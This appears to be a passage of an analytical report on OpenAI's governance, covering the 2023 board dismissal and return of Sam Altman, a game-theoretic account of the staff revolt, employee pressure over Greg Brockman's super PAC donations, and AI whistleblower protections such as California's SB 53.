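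*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. A pattern is hard for a part-time board to establish because any one incident may have an innocent explanation, and each director may have seen only a few of them. A pattern is also hard for a chief executive to rebut, since disproving one example leaves the others.

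Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, worked with Altman every day. She testified that she was concerned he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". When lawyers asked whether she had found him honest with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

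But Murati told the court that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She described her criticisms as entirely about management. The directors had to decide whether the same facts also made him unfit to run an organisation whose board depended on his word, and she seems to have judged this differently from them.

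### The review of GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board, separate from its board of directors, to review models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need this review. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

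Her reason was that she had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the review. If that is right, Altman may have misled her about the legal advice, but the model was still reviewed. Musk's lawyer made the stronger claim that Altman had released the model without a review. Schizer said a board could not tolerate such conduct, but he was asked only to assume that it had happened.

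This episode is easy to confuse with another. According to testimony reported in NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, Microsoft offered an earlier model, GPT-4, to Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists this release as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* probably conflates the two episodes, since its account of McCauley's testimony also links the dispute about legal advice to a launch in India.

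Even a simple question about GPT-4 Turbo was therefore hard for the directors to answer. They could have checked the Deployment Safety Board's records to learn whether the review took place. To learn whether Altman had lied, they needed to ask Kwon what he had told Altman, and ask Altman whether he had misunderstood.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors' main written evidence was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He had discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

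Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He explained that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy made sense if Altman was as manipulative as Sutskever believed, but it also meant Altman could not correct any mistakes in the memo.

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her for events that neither of them had seen. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he wrote that too without asking Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't, he replied that it hadn't occurred to him and that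 he had fully believed Murati.

He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. In 2025 he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review, or even whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he testified, though at the time he had thought he did. In the memo he had suggested several people for the directors to interview, including the research managers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had interviewed them and did not remember discussing it with the other directors.

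These gaps weaken some parts of the memo more than others. Murati knew first-hand how Altman had treated her, and she later repeated her main complaints under oath. The directors had talked to her directly, so they did not depend on Sutskever to report what she thought. Sutskever also said that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman might have had an innocent explanation, such as a change of mind, but Sutskever was not relying on hearsay. The claims about Y Combinator and Stripe were much weaker, and a careful board should have given them almost no weight until someone had checked them.

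Directors can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Sutskever and Murati were both senior witnesses, but where Sutskever was only repeating what Murati had told him, his account did not independently support hers and would repeat any mistake she had made.

Another reason for doubt is that Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Someone who has already reached a conclusion may collect evidence for it and overlook the rest. Toner's own board seat was also at stake. After she published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, he and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. This doesn't prove that their concerns were false, but it means that Altman's critics, like Altman, had private reasons to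 want a particular outcome.

Sutskever later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation". He did not withdraw the memo, and said he had learned no facts that changed his view. He owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate his criticism of its leader.

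### Altman's answer and the outside review

Altman rejected the claim that he was dishonest, telling the jury in May 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer pointed out that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, DW reports. Altman described his dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

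An outside law firm, WilmerHale, had examined Altman's dismissal two years earlier. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned as chief executive, chose the firm in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with Sutskever. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had accurately explained its reasons in public. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had acted within their powers in dismissing him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

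According to the same summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That may still be consistent with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because a director can think a model is safe and object to a false account from the chief executive of how its safety was checked. A director who rarely sees the work needs to be able to believe such accounts, even when nothing has gone wrong.

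The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. Directors may lose trust because a chief executive deceived them, or because they believed inaccurate reports about him, and the remedies would be very different. The full report might settle this, but OpenAI did not publish it, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale had found the old board acted in good faith. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened.

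Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But they had joined the board as a result of the dispute they were reviewing, and the board endorsed Altman and restored his seat when it announced the findings. Outsiders can reasonably accept the published summary's account of the old board's process, because it is specific and Sutskever also called the process rushed. The summary gives them much less basis for judging Altman's honesty.

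### Ways to inform a board

The simplest remedy is for directors to talk to employees without the chief executive present. This can work, since OpenAI's directors learned more from Murati and Sutskever than they had from years of official meetings. The main weakness, also evident in that case, is that directors hear only from people who choose to come forward. They also risk relying on someone who will not defend the information in public. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's complaint that, after Altman's dismissal, Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with directors had influenced the board. Directors could reduce these problems by routinely interviewing a range of managers, so that talking to the board would not mark anyone as a rebel.

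Employees will use such access only if they feel safe. In March 2024 OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three safety researchers dismissed by the company wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had committed a serious breach of trust and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The dispute was about alleged disclosures to an outside organisation, not to directors. But employees who are unsure what they may disclose may become cautious with directors as well, and legal protection for whistleblowers may not remove that fear.

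A board could also have its own staff and budget. Two analysts and a lawyer whom only the board could dismiss might read the safety review records, follow up complaints and tell directors what to ask. The board would then depend less on the chief executive's willingness to share information. According to Adams and Ferreira, strict oversight works best under that condition. At OpenAI, such a staff could probably have found out within a day whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review.

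The evidence that this would work is indirect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires publicly listed companies to pay for advisers the board's audit committee considers necessary. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2004 study by DeFond, Hann and Hu, who found that share prices reacted positively when companies appointed accounting experts to audit committees, but not when they appointed other people. Investors apparently expected these experts to improve oversight, but that doesn't prove the experts did so.

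Accounting also has agreed standards, which AI safety largely lacks. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test their safety. Board staff could much more easily find out whether a test had taken place than whether it was good enough.

A board can also have certain managers report to it directly. If the head of safety review did so, the chief executive could not decide alone what directors heard about a release. Anthropic's trustees, for comparison, have some information rights of their own. Adams and Ferreira analysed the more complete separation in countries such as Germany, where one board manages the company and another supervises it. In their model, a chief executive who values control highly enough tells the managing board everything and the supervisory board nothing. They quote a 1997 description of information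 flow from managers to supervisors as "sparse" in many German companies. A separate supervisory body therefore needs information from people below the chief executive, or it may know even less than an ordinary board.

Such reporting lines can also make an organisation harder to run. In a written list of complaints she gave Altman in 2022, Murati asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others. She thought going around her undermined the company's leadership. A board that regularly goes around its chief executive may cause similar damage, and ambitious managers could use their access to campaign for his or her job. The board could reduce these risks by limiting the direct line to defined subjects, such as safety reviews and conflicts of interest, and telling the chief executive that it exists.

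An outside investigation is the best way to test serious accusations. Investigators can demand documents, question people whom others have only quoted and put the allegations to the accused. WilmerHale's investigation shows that this is feasible at an AI company, though it took about three months. The value of an investigation to the public depends on who hires the investigators and whether anyone publishes their report. A board could address the question of who hires them by choosing a firm before any dispute arises and agreeing then that directors on both sides will receive its full findings.

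OpenAI's directors could have ordered a smaller inquiry in autumn 2023. Interviews with Kwon, Lightcap and the people Sutskever had named might have taken only a couple of weeks. But the directors would have struggled to keep the inquiry secret, and they feared what Altman would do if he found out. Boards sometimes deal with this problem by putting a chief executive on leave during an investigation, which stops him from interfering without deciding whether he is guilty. Staff and investors may treat the leave as a dismissal, but it would have given Altman a chance to answer before the board decided.

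## Dismissing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Thursday, 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, Field reports. The four were Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had stopped trusting what Altman told them. They chose to dismiss him rather than open an inquiry or place him on leave. The other two directors, Altman and Brockman, did not know about the decision, even though Brockman chaired the board.

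The three independent directors had only half the board's votes, so they needed Sutskever's signature to remove Altman. He signed, and the four directors removed Altman, who was back as chief executive within five days.

### From dismissal to settlement

The board told Murati on Thursday night, giving her less than a day to prepare, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. On Friday she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. An unnamed source in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) said Microsoft found out only a minute before the public. On either account, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no time to object or prepare.

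At noon in California, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. At 12:23 Sutskever sent Brockman a link to a second call, where he learned that he was off the board but could stay as president. At about the same time, OpenAI (2023) published the announcement, in which the directors wrote that "a deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid" with them but gave no example. According to *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), OpenAI also declined to explain the charge to reporters. By that night Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers had resigned.

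On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected other reports from that weekend. In one, anonymous sources described a plan for investors and Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power. In another, the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, then hesitated past a 5 p.m. deadline. The second report fits a text Altman later sent Murati, asking why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

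The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or the reverse. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

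He did not know what the obstacles were. One may have been Microsoft, whose 2019 investment gave it a right to approve any merger, according to an OpenAI memo that GeekWire cites. A merger would have given OpenAI an experienced chief executive, but it would also have put employees who had just lost their leader under a competitor whose founders had left OpenAI three years earlier.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman were back at OpenAI's offices, where Murati and other executives wanted the directors to reinstate both men and resign. The directors instead replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati texted Altman that the directors had given her all their reasons why he could not run the company, and she told Nadella that she would not sign what was apparently the board's statement defending its decision.

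That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). On Saturday, Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary for them, Microsoft RAI Inc., within hours.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign their letter to the board. Field counts more than 750 signatures, while 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Bloomberg report, puts the number at more than 700 out of about 770 employees.

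By early Monday Sutskever had signed too. He told the jury in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. The three independents still had a majority after he changed sides, with three of the four remaining seats. But they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI and could defend the decision to its scientists. They could not fully count on Shear either, because according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

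On Tuesday, 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo on a new board, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, California time.

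Altman had discussed candidates for the new board with Microsoft by text message. GeekWire later obtained the uncensored messages, in which Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella said the board could have ignored his suggestions. It was legally free to do so, but his offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff gave it a reason not to.

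### What each party could gain or lose

The timing was especially bad for employees. OpenAI was about to let them sell part of their stakes to investors at a valuation above $80 billion, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter. These stakes were units that entitled them to part of the company's profits, and a key employee's units would have been worth $10 million or more. After the dismissal, SemiAnalysis assumed that the sale would not go ahead.

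| Party | If the dismissal held | If Altman returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors | Control of OpenAI, possibly with few staff left; no shares to lose | Loss of most of their seats, but a working organisation |
| Sutskever | A new chief executive; risk to his stake and his research group | Loss of his board seat; a safer stake |
| Altman | Loss of his office, with Microsoft or a new company as alternatives | His office back, and proof that staff would follow him |
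| Microsoft | Risk to a $13 billion investment and to products built on OpenAI's models | A safer investment and a board it had helped to vet |
| Other investors | Possible loss of most of their stakes' value | Recovery of that value |
| Employees | A doubtful share sale and an unknown leader | A likely share sale and a familiar leader |

Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including the pay and unvested equity (stakes that employees had not yet fully earned) it would have to match. Nadella said in his deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been the staff joining competitors. Microsoft's shareholders apparently liked the plan. The company's market value rose by $63 billion on the Monday after the announcement (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*),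 although a share price can move for several reasons in one day.

The independent directors were the only people in the table with no money at stake. OpenAI had designed the board this way so that these directors could put the mission first. This design also meant they were asking hundreds of others to bear a financial loss they would not share.

### The reversal as a game

A two-move game captures much of what happened. The board first chooses whether to yield, by reinstating Altman and giving up most of its seats, or hold firm. If it holds firm, the staff decide whether to stay or leave for Microsoft. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

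| Outcome | Board's payoff | Staff's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board yields | 4 | 10 |
| The board holds firm and the staff stay | 10 | 3 |
| The board holds firm and the staff leave | 1 | 6 |

The staff most want Altman to return. If he doesn't, they would rather move to Microsoft, where they would keep their leader, their colleagues and roughly the same pay, than stay at a weakened OpenAI with no share sale. The board most wants to replace Altman and keep the organisation together, but it would rather take him back than have legal control of an organisation with no staff.

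We solve the game by starting with the last move. If the board holds firm, the staff leave, because leaving is worth 6 to them and staying is worth 3. The directors can foresee this, so they yield, which gives them 4 instead of 1. Nobody has to leave, because the threat is credible, meaning that the staff would want to carry it out if the board held firm.

The directors could not be certain of this in November 2023. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and employees who signed would not have to leave if the board yielded. Some of them would probably have stayed even if it had held firm. If p is the chance of a mass departure, holding firm is worth 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p, to the board. This exceeds the 4 it would get from yielding only if p is below two thirds. The directors could therefore doubt many of the signatures and still have good reason to yield.

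Microsoft's offer probably did most to make the threat credible. Without it, employees would have had to find new jobs separately and might have lost their unvested equity, so their payoff from leaving might have been only 2. In that case they would have stayed, and the board could have held firm. The offer also helped employees act together. Anyone who left alone risked losing colleagues and money for nothing, but the letter let each employee see that almost everyone else was ready to go to Microsoft.

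The directors could instead have made staying more attractive. If investors had promised to go ahead with the share sale and employees had trusted the new chief executive, staying might have been worth 7. The staff would then have turned down Microsoft's offer, and the dismissal would have stood.

The result would also have changed if the directors had minded less about OpenAI losing its staff. A board that values the empty organisation at 5 instead of 1 holds firm whatever the staff do. Sutskever recalled executives saying at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Murati seems to have thought the directors would hold firm, since she told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits".

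Toner's position makes some sense for a charity that exists to make AI safe, and Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with it. But Microsoft's offer weakened her argument, because the same scientists would have built the same kind of models at an ordinary for-profit company with no charity overseeing them. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar, similarly told MacLellan (2023), for *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, that the board might have endangered the mission by giving up control over the direction of AI.

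Microsoft's threat to hire the staff was credible too. Hiring them would have been expensive, but Nadella only had to prefer that to losing them to a competitor. The investors' reported threat to sue was weaker, because a lawsuit would have taken months or years and the directors' main duty was to the charity's mission. Microsoft could have hurt OpenAI at once by withholding computing power, but it could hardly have done so for long, because its own products depended on OpenAI's models.

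The game leaves out bargaining over the terms on which the directors would reinstate Altman. He preferred OpenAI to Microsoft, and the directors could still deny him a quick return, so they had something to trade. This may explain why he accepted an investigation, a board without himself or Brockman, and keeping a director who had voted to dismiss him. He told Microsoft's executives that the deal was "bullshit but i want to save this".

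### Why the directors lost

Many observers blamed the process. Sutskever testified that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He also said he had not spoken often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before the discussions about Altman began. Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The experts MacLellan interviewed criticised the board's small size, the exclusion of its chair and the failure to prepare investors. They also criticised the announcement's timing on a Friday afternoon, which left employees no time to discuss the news with their managers.

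These mistakes clearly lost the board support. Robertson and colleagues report that Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". But more experienced boards also give in to pressure. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the board of the chip maker Nvidia voted unanimously in November 2026 to reinstate Huang as chief executive, days after its chair had said it did not intend to. Huang had resigned, and the pressure came from President Trump, not from a staff revolt. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report that Trump, who had no vote, took credit for the decision.

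Another explanation is that the directors never gave a convincing reason. Nadella said he heard nothing more specific than the public statement, and Shear had to ask for evidence after taking the job. Lightcap's memo weakened the board's case further by ruling out the kinds of wrongdoing that might have persuaded staff to accept the decision. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been an "evil coup". If they were, employees had a simple account of events from the two men and almost nothing from the board to weigh against it.

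A fuller explanation might have won over some employees and made Nadella more cautious, but it probably would not have been enough by itself. Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone outside the board, and she still wanted him back after hearing the directors' reasons again on Sunday.

Employees' financial motives are harder to separate from their loyalty. The share sale gave them a strong financial incentive to undo the dismissal, but they may also have admired Altman, feared for their work or resented how the board had treated them. The letter doesn't show which motives mattered most, because nearly everyone signed it and there are almost no non-signers to compare them with. The early resignations are better evidence of loyalty. Brockman, Pachocki and the others left on Friday, two days before Nadella's public offer, when leaving looked financially risky. Scott wrote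 that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign as well.

Sutskever had long wanted Altman gone, but he appears to have changed sides because he thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise. He had a stake in OpenAI, but testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing it. Other employees could have reasoned the same way without being greedy or devoted to Altman. In 2026, Murati still believed that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return, although she had helped to arrange it and so had some reason to think it necessary.

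The directors also had legal power but little leverage. They could choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Zilis remembered Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Microsoft had no board seat, but it had strong means of influencing the dispute from outside.

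This lack of leverage best explains why the directors had to yield once almost everyone opposed them, but it does not explain why the opposition was nearly unanimous. The same board might well have succeeded in removing a less popular chief executive, or in removing Altman when no share sale was pending. The dismissal was already difficult, and the rushed process and the board's failure to explain its decision probably made it impossible by giving employees with very different motives the same reason to sign the letter.

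### What a workable removal procedure needs

A board that expects resistance should investigate before it votes. The findings would help the directors decide whether dismissal is justified and later give staff and partners a reason to believe the directors. But each additional witness may warn the chief executive. If each person who knows has an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 11% with four people and about 46% with twenty.

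Delay was also risky for OpenAI's directors because their majority was fragile. It existed only because several directors had happened to leave in quick succession. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, whose seat was already in doubt, his critics would have held only three of six votes. A board can protect itself by agreeing beforehand that nobody will add or remove directors while an investigation of the chief executive is open.

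A board that dismisses a chief executive also needs a successor who has seen the evidence and will defend the decision in public. Murati had seen the evidence, but she did not defend the decision after the board appointed her. Toner testified that Murati wanted the directors to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how opinion would turn and did not realise that her own support would influence it and legitimise the decision.

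Approaching a possible successor early is risky because that person may refuse and tell the chief executive. An internal candidate also gains from the dismissal, so the directors should not rely on them as their main witness. The board can partly solve these problems by keeping an emergency succession plan and discussing it every year. Then a conversation about who could take over doesn't reveal that a dismissal is planned, and the board has to share the accusations with only one or two people shortly before it acts.

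The board should announce a reason specific enough for employees to judge. OpenAI's directors could have described two or three incidents they had verified, said which suspicions they had rejected, and given senior managers more detail in private that afternoon. Specific charges may expose witnesses, invite a lawsuit and give the chief executive something concrete to rebut. The risk of rebuttal is partly an advantage, since a board whose case cannot withstand rebuttal should probably not have dismissed anyone. Lawyers also need time to check such a statement, perhaps several days, and news of the planned dismissal may leak before they finish.

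Terms with key partners matter most in the game, because they change what staff gain by leaving. An investor like Microsoft could promise to keep supplying computing power after a change of chief executive and, for say 90 days, not to recruit the company's staff as a group. Investors could also agree to go ahead with a planned share sale at a newly negotiated price. The recruitment promise would have to be narrow, since California law protects employees' freedom to change jobs and competition authorities dislike no-hire agreements. It also would not bind competitors. On the Monday after the dismissal, Murati was already worried about losing researchers to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or to Musk.

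The directors could not have negotiated such terms in the week of the dismissal without alerting Microsoft, and Nadella was in close touch with Altman. They would have had to obtain them well before then, for example when Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI had something valuable to offer in return at that point, and negotiating would not have revealed a plan to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft would probably have asked for advance notice of any dismissal or a say in choosing the successor, and either would have made the board less independent of its largest investor.

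## Employees as a check on leaders

OpenAI's staff had no vote on who ran the company in November 2023, yet Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute. Employees of AI companies rarely have formal authority over what their employer builds or releases, but they have real authority because a leader who ignores them may lose both information and months of progress. They tend to learn of problems before directors do. Few people know how to train the most advanced models, and competitors pay a great deal to hire those who do.

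Hirschman's account of exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) helps explain when employees can check their leaders. A manager has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could easily resign, but if leaving is too easy, people may go without arguing. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people stay longer than they otherwise would and try to change the organisation first. It strengthens voice only while leaving remains possible, because managers can safely ignore someone who will never go.

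AI researchers may be loyal to a mission, a leader or their colleagues, and these loyalties can conflict. OpenAI's staff backed their leaders against the board in 2023, but in 2026 some of them turned against one of those leaders, Greg Brockman.

### OpenAI's staff and Brockman's donations

OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

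Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules. But Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the group spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state law imposing safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Bores narrowly lost his race for Congress. Staff were also disappointed that OpenAI itself had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

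Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already told staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. This did not satisfy employees who objected to how the company's president spent his own money. They took their concerns to Lehane's team, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed him to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

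On 1 June Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a public statement, according to internal messages reported by Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said that the company had not donated to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

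Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July, Fearn still described the first $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The public learned of the change only in September, when the New York Times obtained the message.

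Some employees went further and funded Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. By mid-July, seven of them had given it more than $215,000, including $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. The group had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of Leading the Future's $75.8 million.

Staff pressure may not have caused Brockman's decision. Leading the Future had expected the second donation in the first quarter of 2026, so the money was already late before the May meeting. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in presenting the reversal as a victory. Brockman's message is better evidence, because he explained himself to employees by citing the effect on them. Their pressure probably explains the statement in June and his promise to staff, but it may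 only have confirmed doubts he already had about the money.

OpenAI's change of policy may matter more. In the weeks after employees complained, the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence but does not establish that the complaints caused the change.

The employees also had no good way to check what the company told them. The June statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who ran an affiliated group, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had provided any money. The episode did not reduce Brockman's power either. By August he was running OpenAI's daily operations, according to *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026). That month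 he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, as The Information reported in *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

People who resign can often speak more freely than those who stay, but until May 2024 OpenAI used its exit agreements to prevent this. It asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

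After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat to take back equity could have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out. People who signed to protect their money had promised not to criticise the company, so the few who refused to sign were the most likely to expose it.

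In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Every signatory then working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned equity to punish such criticism. They would create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would allow open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. Under the fourth and most contentious principle, companies would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information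 about risks public after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry that one employee's mistaken judgement would expose its secrets. The signatories answered that employees would not need to go public if an adequate anonymous channel existed.

In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules it required of its suppliers.

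### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California was the first state to address the complaint about risks that are not illegal. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers. The law also bans rules and contracts that prevent such reports, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

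A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That person may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

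Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). The summaries could give a board like OpenAI's in 2023 some of the information it lacked. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees, as CalMatters notes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

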